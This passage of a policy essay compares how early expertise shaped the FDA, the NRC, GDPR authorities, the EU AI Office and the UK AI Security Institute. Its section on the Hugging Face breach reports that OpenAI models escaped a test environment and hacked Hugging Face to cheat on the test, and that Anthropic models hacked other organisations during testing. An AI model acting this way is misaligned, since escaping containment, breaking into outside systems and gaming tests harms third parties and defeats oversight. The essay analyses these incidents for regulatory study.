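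| What broke the pattern | Mass poisoning in 1937 and thalidomide in 1961–62 | Three Mile Island in 1979 and new reactor types | National authorities overruling one another |

### From chemists to clinical trials

The United States passed its first general law on food and drugs in 1906. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry enforced it under Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist, who had campaigned for the law for years. The law banned adulterated and misbranded products. Companies had to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol, but could sell a medicine without showing that it was safe.

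The rule happened to match what the staff could measure, but their skills weren't the main reason it stayed narrow. A chemist could test whether a bottle contained morphine, but not whether its contents cured cancer. The bureau tried to go further anyway, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law's ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. A year later Congress amended the law to cover such claims, but only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud people.

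The bureau's successor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had its own pharmacologists by the mid-1930s. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because it was mislabelled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and the bill became law in 1938. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), the standard political history of the FDA, credits the agency's own scientists with a large part in what followed. The statute required evidence only of safety, but reviewers increasingly asked whether a drug worked, since a risk that is acceptable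 in a cure for pneumonia may not be in a useless pill. Carpenter argues that FDA officials had been developing the idea of an effectiveness requirement in practice for years before Congress enacted one in 1962.

The thalidomide case is probably the best historical evidence for the weak claim. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had training in medicine and pharmacology and was one of eleven doctors reviewing drugs for the agency, four of them part-time. She found the evidence poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. Before the company could satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth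 defects. A less knowledgeable reviewer working under the same law could have let the deadline pass.

But Kelsey's review was one person's decision, made 54 years after the first federal drug law. The 1962 statute also changed much more than her review could have. It required companies to show that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The agency then needed clinicians and statisticians much more than it needed Wiley's chemists.

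The FDA did not at first have enough scientists to carry out the drug law passed in 1962. Thousands of drugs had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and the new law required the agency to judge whether they worked. In 1966 the FDA turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside experts assessed more than 3,000 products. The agency brought in this expertise late and on a large scale, and it had enough scientists of its own to act on the results.

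The drug case is evidence against the strong claim if one starts in 1906, because the agency's main instrument changed from chemical analysis after sale to a review before sale, and then to a review based largely on clinical trials. The case fits the strong claim better if one starts in 1938, because companies still need the FDA's permission and still have to submit the evidence. They have also paid fees towards the cost of that review since 1992. It is easy to pick the starting date that suits the argument.

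It is also unclear how much of the approach since 1938 comes from the staff. Public anger and a new statute mattered both times. The requirement for evidence before sale may also have lasted because it works fairly well, rather than because of imprinting.

### The rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited

American nuclear regulators began with much more expertise than the drug regulators. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran national laboratories and had designed reactors. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both promoting and regulating civil nuclear power. Its first licensing rules, from 1956, required a company to get a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. This two-step process suited an industry whose companies often began building before they had finished the design.

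The commission's experts reviewed each plant by imagining serious accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and asking whether the safety equipment could cope. They also took advice from a committee of outside reactor scientists. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, describes critics' growing doubts that the AEC could strictly regulate an industry it was also promoting. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975.

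The NRC was legally a new agency, but it took over most of the AEC's regulatory staff, along with its rules, licences and methods for analysing accidents. This is fairly close to the test in which the law changes and the staff stay. Congress had removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power, yet the technical approach changed little at first, as the early-expertise view predicts. This could also be because the same companies were still running the same reactors and Congress hadn't asked for a different technical approach.

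The NRC also inherited a large study that could have exposed a weakness in that approach. The AEC had commissioned it to estimate the probability of many possible chains of failures, and the final version appeared in 1975. It indicated that small leaks and human errors contributed a good deal to the risk. Other experts criticised the study for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

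Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and paying too little attention to the people who ran it.

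This is hard to blame on a shortage of engineers at the founding. If anything, the founding engineers were so strong in one kind of analysis that it crowded out others, which is close to Collingridge's worry about experts who are too sure of their approach. The accident led the NRC to require better operator training and control rooms, strengthen emergency planning, and gradually make more use of the probability studies it had been reluctant to use. In 1995 it adopted a formal policy of using them more widely.

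The newest licensing rules show what remains of the original approach. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that suit many kinds of reactor, and the commission published its proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024. Much of the older rulebook assumes a reactor cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 instead sets out what a design has to achieve, lets the applicant propose how, and makes risk estimates central. In Hall's terms, this replaces some of the policy instruments.

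Other parts of the proposal are much older. It keeps a limit of 25 rem on the radiation a person at the edge of the site could receive in any two hours after a serious accident. The AEC adopted that number in 1962, although the method for calculating the dose has changed. Companies may also keep using the older rules, and some prefer to. Kairos Power, which is developing a reactor with a molten-salt coolant, received a construction permit in December 2023 under rules that go back to 1956. TerraPower, whose reactor uses liquid sodium, applied under the same rules a few months later.

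That could be path dependence, since lawyers and engineers know how the old process works. It could also be a sensible choice, because a two-step licence still lets a company start building before it has settled every detail. The nuclear case is a poor test of imprinting for most of its history because the technology changed so little, though the next ten years should be more revealing. Every commercial power reactor now operating in the United States uses ordinary water as its coolant, so we would expect the NRC to keep people and rules suited to those reactors.

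In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order may interrupt the test of the early-expertise view. If the old approach now disappears quickly, it will be hard to argue that early expertise had locked it in. If the staff instead carry the old criteria over into the new rules, the view will have a much better example than it has today.

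### Data protection with few technologists

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and gave the national authorities the same text to enforce. This makes them easier to compare, but the comparison is imperfect because most of the authorities were much older than the law. France's dates from 1978 and Ireland's from 1989, so they brought existing staff and habits to the GDPR.

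Few of those staff were technologists. In *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020), Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner counted them for Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser. Only a handful of the 28 national authorities, which then included Britain's, had more than ten technology specialists. Almost a third of all the specialists worked in Germany. Britain's authority was the largest, with about 680 staff, but only around 3% of them worked on technical privacy problems. Ireland's had about 20 specialists, although it was the lead authority for many of the world's biggest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there.

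Comparable counts since then are scarce, but the shortage seems to have lasted, at least in part. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from authorities in all 27 member states for *GDPR in practice* (2024) and found that many authorities still had trouble hiring and keeping technical experts, partly because companies pay more.

Enforcement has still grown a lot. The Irish authority had about 30 employees in 2014 and nearly 200 by 2022. In December 2020 it imposed its first fine on a large technology company under the GDPR, fining Twitter €450,000. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion. According to a January 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper, fines under the GDPR since 2018 totaled about €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed a little over €4 billion.

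Some of the largest of those figures arose because national authorities can overrule each other in cross-border cases, through a joint body called the European Data Protection Board. The Irish authority had proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million in 2021, and the board's decision led it to impose €225 million. In the Meta case it had not proposed a fine at all. The other authorities had not given Ireland any more engineers, so much of the difference came from the law's decision-making procedure rather than from hiring.

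Comparing Ireland with Spain also weakens the case for staffing as the main cause. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that Spain's authority had a smaller budget than Ireland's but produced ten times as many draft decisions in cross-border cases. The Irish cases may well have been harder, because few Spanish companies are as complicated as Google or as willing to go to court. Critics of Ireland also offer the political explanation that its economy depends heavily on these companies.

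Still, the cases authorities choose seem to fit what their staff can do. Most of Ireland's largest fines concerned whether a company had a legal basis for using data, explained that use clearly to users or was allowed to send data abroad. A lawyer can decide much of this from documents. When the facts are technical, an authority without the staff to check them may have to trust the company. In 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over access to Europeans' data from China. TikTok had said throughout the inquiry that it did not store this data on servers in China, but shortly before the decision it told the authority that some had been stored there.

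The French authority has worked differently in at least one area. French law has let it inspect websites remotely since 2014. In March 2020 its staff visited Google's French site and found, without having to ask Google, that the site placed advertising cookies (small files that track a visitor) on their computer before they had agreed to anything. The authority fined Google €100 million that December. But the cookie rules come from a different law, under which France did not have to hand the case to Ireland, so even this comparison mixes a difference in skills with a difference in legal power.

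The GDPR has been in force for only eight years, too short a time to show effects lasting decades. National authorities have enforced the same text very differently, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from early technical staff, because countries also differ in their politics, their authorities' workloads and the companies headquartered there. In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases from 2027. If slow authorities then speed up without hiring many technologists, procedure will look more important than it does now.

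### Expertise when a disaster arrives

Sudden changes in drug and nuclear regulation followed disasters, which suggests that an agency's founding years don't decide everything. But the agencies responded with expertise and methods that already existed. When the elixir killed people in 1937, the FDA already employed pharmacologists who could explain what had gone wrong and what kind of evidence would have prevented it. When Congress wanted a stricter law in 1962, reviewers had already spent years asking whether drugs worked. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could expand a method available since 1975.

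This suggests a different version of the early-expertise view, in which an agency needs expertise by the time of the next crisis. A disaster makes politicians willing to act, but they usually have to act within months, and they tend to use ideas that someone has already worked out. Specialists at the agency can supply those ideas. Without them, the agency may have to take a proposal from the industry or whoever else has one ready.

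On this view, a government that missed the founding period could still hire in time. The FDA added its pharmacologists about thirty years after the 1906 law and its statisticians mostly after 1962, and it is now the usual example of a technically strong regulator. This suggests that a weak start can be repaired. But the repair took a long time, and in both cases people died or suffered serious harm before Congress gave the agency the powers it needed.

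There are at least two reasons to be careful with this pattern. Historians write much more about disasters that led to reform than about those that led nowhere, so the successful cases may be unusual. Experts also disagree about what a disaster means. Before Three Mile Island, some people at the NRC understood the 1975 study and others had good reasons to distrust it, and the agency followed the second group until the accident.

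## How the EU wrote its AI law before it hired the enforcers

The EU wrote its AI law without experienced reviewers in place, whereas the United States already had them for drugs in 1962. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission created the AI Office a month later. Some officials who had worked on the proposal moved into the Office, including its head, Lucilla Sioli, but most of the specialists meant to test models arrived after the text was settled.

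### From the 2021 proposal to the deal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 treated AI much like machinery or toys. A company would check a high-risk system before selling it, and national authorities would police the market afterwards. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission also assumed that governments would need few new staff, estimating in its impact assessment that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time people.

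The Commission had technical advice from a group of 52 outside experts, who worked for it from 2018 to 2020, and from its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre. It had no team that tested advanced models, but hardly any government had one in 2021.

General-purpose AI came into the text in stages. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between national governments, suggested a clause that mostly kept such systems out of the Act. In May 2022 France proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to them, and the governments agreed on a version of this in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The deal reached three weeks later included binding duties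 and a code of practice.

Lawmakers settled most of the rules for advanced models in about six months. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, the governments approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

### From opening the Office to the first requests

The Commission opened its first hiring calls for the Office on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). At the end of May it announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff and start work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

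The Office's biggest early task was the code of practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act's broad duties. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, with comments from almost a thousand participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the chairs finished the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

For the next year, the duties applied to companies but the Commission couldn't enforce them. That year ended on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They included additional questions for developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision before these requests as very cooperative.

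### How many people the Office had

The Office took about two years to reach the size announced for its opening. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Office had around 85 staff six months after it opened, and that only about 30 of them worked on implementing the Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and plans to hire another 35 by the end of that year.

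*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed of several staffing figures for 2026. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a later New York Times report that gave a rounder number for the safety unit.

| Date | Whole Office | AI safety unit | Source |
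|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 (planned) | No figure | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | About 85 | No figure | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | No figure | 36 | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | Soares |
| Late September 2026 | No figure | About 40 | Uuk |

Arrivals, departures and different ways of counting could explain the small gaps between the safety unit's staffing figures. The unit probably had between 36 and 42 people throughout the summer. The Office's other enforcement unit, for regulation and compliance, had 34. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the two units, one fewer than the total of the official's figures.

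An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), added to the confusion. It said the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission had proposed these posts, but Soares explains that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety unit also had 38 people, apparently by coincidence. Adding the two numbers gives a unit of 76, which did not exist when enforcement began.

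The total also overstates how prepared the Office was, because half of its 145 people worked outside the two enforcement units, in areas such as research funding, robotics and international relations.

### Why hiring took so long

Between December 2024 and July 2026 the Office grew by about 60 people, or roughly three a month. Pay is one reason it didn't grow faster. Transformer found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax. That is decent by academic standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's pay scales also leave managers little room to offer more to an unusually good candidate.

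The Commission can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance their nationalities. Many European AI researchers have moved to the United States or prefer to work in London or Paris. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025.

The hiring procedure is slow. In December 2024, nine months after the first calls for technology specialists, the Commission was still recruiting from those calls (European Commission, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, 2024). Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The 2024 hiring rounds eventually brought in 27 technology specialists.

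A more recent call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), still requires candidates to know two EU languages, fill in a form and register separately in the EU's recruitment database. If a post opens, the Commission may invite the best matches to a computer-based test or an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

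Under the six-year limit, a specialist who joined in 2024 on this kind of contract has to leave by 2030, so these first hires can't spend decades choosing successors who resemble themselves. The permanent officials, who are more often lawyers and policy specialists, would probably have more say over later hiring.

The most senior technical posts were among the slowest to fill. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel complained that the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. They also worried that the Commission would look for the adviser only among its own staff, where it was unlikely to find a leading AI scientist. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate,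 a computer scientist from Oxford, by the time enforcement began, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Office therefore had few people with experience of testing models while the chairs wrote the code. Among them were Jan Brauner from Oxford and the RAND research institute, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Without a permanent head, a few good researchers could not have set the Office's direction as easily as the first scientists at the British institute set the direction there.

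### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier would pass that threshold in less than twelve days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception.

Compute was the best measure available to anyone at the time. President Biden's executive order had used it less than six weeks before the EU deal, even though the American government had many more technical staff. A staff shortage could explain the EU's choice, since officials don't have to test the model and the developer has to make the case for an exemption, but no drafting record shows that negotiators chose compute because the Commission lacked testers.

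Politics explains the choice of a threshold at least as well. Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models, while France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding ones. A high threshold let both sides accept strict duties for a few models. The Commission said in December 2023 that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both made by American companies. A lower threshold would have brought European companies closer to the strict rules and made the deal harder to reach.

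The statute lets the Commission change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and other indicators, and designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users and several other criteria. A small safety unit has a reason not to use the more technical of these powers.

The guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 are more relevant to the claim about lasting effects, because they used compute to answer two further questions. A model that can generate text, images or video now generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴.

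The guidelines describe compute as an imperfect proxy. The Office had technical specialists by then, so it can't have kept the measure only because nobody understood the alternatives. It may have preferred consistency with the statute, or found that nothing else was as easy to apply. Either way, companies now need to track compute for three legal purposes, and replacing the measure will be harder than it was in 2024.

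The threshold also affects how much work the staff have. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, a safety unit of 38 would have about three to eight models per person by the end of 2028. Many would be closely related models from the same few companies, which would make them easier to oversee than the same number of unrelated models. Even so, raising the threshold may become attractive just because it shortens the list.

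### Outside chairs for the code

The evidence of a staff shortage is stronger here. The Commission had to produce a detailed technical document within nine months of the Act's entry into force, and it began before it had a head of AI safety. Voss wrote in December 2024 that only a small team was working on the code. The outside chairs included people the Office could hardly have hired, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical risk mitigation.

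But the decision to share the drafting came before the staff shortage. The Act requires the Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice and allows it to invite developers, academics and civil society to take part. Negotiators wrote these provisions in 2023, partly as a concession to the governments that had asked for codes of conduct. In mid-2024, some members of Parliament complained that developers might end up writing the code themselves. Appointing independent chairs addressed that complaint, and would have been useful for that purpose even if the Office had been well staffed.

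When the Office needed a code on labelling AI-generated content in 2026, independent experts prepared that one too, Politis reports. The Office had many more staff by then than in 2024, which is weak evidence that the shortage was not the only reason for using outsiders. The Office may think outsiders make a code more credible, or it may have got used to working this way, which would be a small case of path dependence.

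The arrangement has worked reasonably well so far. By mid-September 2025, twenty-seven companies had signed the general-purpose code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A text written entirely by officials would probably not have attracted many more signatures. The disadvantage is that the chairs have returned to their other jobs, while the Office has to judge whether companies follow the code.

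### The delay of the high-risk rules

The Act's rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and member governments adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028.

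The official reason for the delay was that companies had nothing to comply with. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check products against them. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the organisations were late. They are private and rely heavily on industry experts, so more staff in Brussels would have helped only a little. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which a larger compliance unit might well have met.

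Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. According to Uuk, The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, as had shortages of staff and money.

The choice of what to postpone suggests that the AI Office's headcount wasn't decisive. The Omnibus didn't change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, although those rules depend most directly on the Office's technical staff. It also made the Office responsible for AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model and for those integrated into very large online platforms. A Commission trying mainly to protect a small office would hardly have added to its work. Late standards and pressure from companies explain the delay better, and giving in to the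 companies would have been much harder to defend if the standards had been on time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The rules faced their first serious test shortly before the Office could enforce them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, as Stan reported. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to ABC News.

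The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before the company puts it on the market. According to Uuk, the New York Times therefore described the breach as a murky area for enforcement. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its models inside the laboratory, so an escape probably doesn't count as such testing.

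Other parts of the Act suggest that some duties apply before a model is released. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. They must also report serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could argue that these duties would make little sense if everything before release were exempt, but the company could answer that the exemption covers the whole Act and that the duties begin only when the model goes on sale.

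The answer may depend on whether each of the two models was already available in the EU. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Office's response. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cited that report and said that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

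Drafters with more technical expertise might have foreseen this. The general danger was known. The Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping AI under human control. In early 2023, months before the deal, METR had tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. Someone who had run such tests would probably have asked what happens if the test itself causes harm.

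The drafting history makes an oversight more plausible. Parliament's text of June 2023 exempted the testing of AI systems, the ordinary products the Act was first written for. This makes sense for software that sorts job applicants, which can do little damage before anyone uses it. The final text extended the exemption to models, but a model that can act on its own may be dangerous during testing. Tired negotiators could easily have overlooked this in December 2023.

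Lawmakers wanted to reassure companies and universities that the Act would leave research alone, and European product law usually starts to apply when a product reaches the market. An expert who noticed the gap would still have had to persuade lawmakers to make an exception for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

California's SB 53, which lawmakers passed in 2025 after experts had advised the governor, does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This suggests that expert advice can help, but SB 53's drafters also had two more years of evidence than the EU's. More expertise in Brussels would probably have produced a clearer text, perhaps with a duty to report accidents during testing. It would have been less likely to give the Office power over the tests themselves.

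The breach also exposed a problem that no wording of the law could have solved. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An office with the technical standing of the British institute might have heard sooner.

### National authorities

National authorities have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, and their preparations are further behind. The Act requires them to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but it sets no number. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact. This measures administrative delay more than expertise, though a country that hasn't chosen an authority is unlikely to have hired its engineers.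 The European Commission said in August that effective enforcement would depend on member states giving these authorities adequate resources. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives them until December 2027 to hire people.

### The Commission's defence and Voss's criticism

The Commission's defence is partly that headcount understates what the Office can do. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports them, and Anthropic had offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, although the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. The Commission has blamed earlier staff cuts of 5% for limiting its ability to take on new tasks,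 according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

The Commission also points to its powers. In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. He was right about the law, but before recalling a model used by millions of people, the Commission would need evidence that survives in court, and the companies could challenge that evidence with far more experts than the safety unit has.

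Voss has argued the opposite since 2024. He wrote that a central part of the political deal was to gather AI expertise from across the EU in a strong central office, and the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the Act. Voss wanted the two enforcement units to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. They had 72 in July 2026. The Commission hoped to offer roughly 40 contract posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 112 if it filled them all and nobody left. Uuk reports that in autumn 2026 Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology.

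Voss is more convincing on speed. The Commission had two and a half years between the deal and the start of enforcement, and it reached its planned total for the whole Office only at the end of that period. His target of 200 is harder to judge, because nobody has publicly worked out how many people it takes to supervise perhaps a dozen important developers. The Office did send its first requests within three weeks. The EU example is mildly encouraging for those who think law should come first and expertise can follow, since the staff did arrive, but they came too late to help with the statute and mostly too late to lead work on the code.

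### What would show a lasting mark

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". No one can tell whether early understaffing has a lasting effect until the understaffing ends. If the Office is still short of specialists in 2032 and still relies on documents, the shortage at that time would be enough to explain the reliance.

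Suppose instead that the two units grow to 200 people, including 80 who can test models, and that companies give them good access. The Office could then run its own evaluations regularly, and the Commission could use its existing powers to add capability benchmarks to the compute threshold. If both happened within a few years, the slow start would have delayed the Office without locking in its approach. If the Office kept sending questionnaires and counting computing operations, and its new testers found that the forms, databases and career paths had no place for their results, the case would be good support for the early-expertise view.

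The reasons officials give would also matter. If they kept using compute because benchmarks proved easy to manipulate, that would be an ordinary technical judgment.

The testing exemption is a separate check, because only legislators can change it. If they close the gap soon after the Hugging Face breach, the mistake will have lasted about three years from the deal and won't have been permanent. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. By then the first specialists will have been at the Office for about four years, and it should be possible to see whether they wrote the technical parts of the evaluation themselves or had to ask the companies.

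## How national AI safety institutes have affected the first rules

The EU passed its AI law before hiring people who could test advanced models, whereas Britain has employed such people since 2023 and still has no law for them to enforce. If experts hired before a law exists help to shape it, their influence should be easiest to find in Britain, where ministers have been able to consult a technical team for three years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The American, South Korean and Japanese bodies are useful comparisons because the interval between hiring experts and passing a law differed between the countries.

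### From taskforce to Security Institute

Britain set part of its AI policy before anyone in government could test an advanced model. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that by 2022 the government had told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach to how people use AI, and had avoided regulating the technology itself.

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. But in a January 2024 hiring notice carried by Wired-Gov, the institute's recruiters argued that governments could write effective rules for AI only if they understood the technology better.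 They were hiring people to lead teams on cyber misuse and loss of control, which are still among the institute's main subjects.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics saw a turn towards defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

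The government also said the institute would not work on bias. If ministers base a first law on what their own experts can test, it will probably cover weapons and cyber-attacks but not discrimination, because the institute has no team that measures it. Even the institute's influence on the law would be partly political, because ministers chose its subjects.

### Hiring around the civil service rules

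The institute could not have hired the specialists it wanted through the ordinary procedure, because they were among the most sought-after people in their fields and had firm expectations about how employers recruit. In 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

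One solution was to hire people without the open competition that civil service jobs normally require. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing, appointed for 24 months, and a Head of Alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) among the institute's appointments by exception. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to questions about such appointments explains that many of the recent ones were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service lacked.

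The government used a similar workaround for pay, adding an allowance to researchers' salaries so that it didn't have to change its pay scales for everyone else. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher* advertisement offered a base salary of £42,495 at the lowest of three levels, plus a "technical talent allowance" of at least £42,505. At the highest level, the base salary was £68,770 and total pay was £125,000 to £135,000. The allowance therefore made up about half of a researcher's pay.

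This gave the institute more than 100 technical staff in about three years, but temporary appointments make it harder for founders to have a lasting influence in person.

Senior staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have nevertheless had direct access to prime ministers. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the same time. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director by November, had earlier advised Sunak on AI. A regulator's head of testing would rarely have such access to a prime minister. Because this access leaves few public documents, the institute may well have had more influence than anyone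 can now trace.

The director's job has moved closer to policy. The Civil Service's 2026 advertisement for the post, *Director AISI*, included "how the UK should respond" among the questions the government had created the institute to answer.

### Access that another government can interrupt

The institute tests models before release only because developers let it. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), relying on a Telegraph report, described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety.

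Even a short interruption of 17 days could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release. The institute had the same staff, computers and software throughout, but could do much less with them during those days.

A British law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain. The institute would then no longer have to rely on developers' goodwill, but the American government could still tell developers to refuse the tests, and a developer facing conflicting demands might decide not to sell in Britain.

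### What the institute has measured

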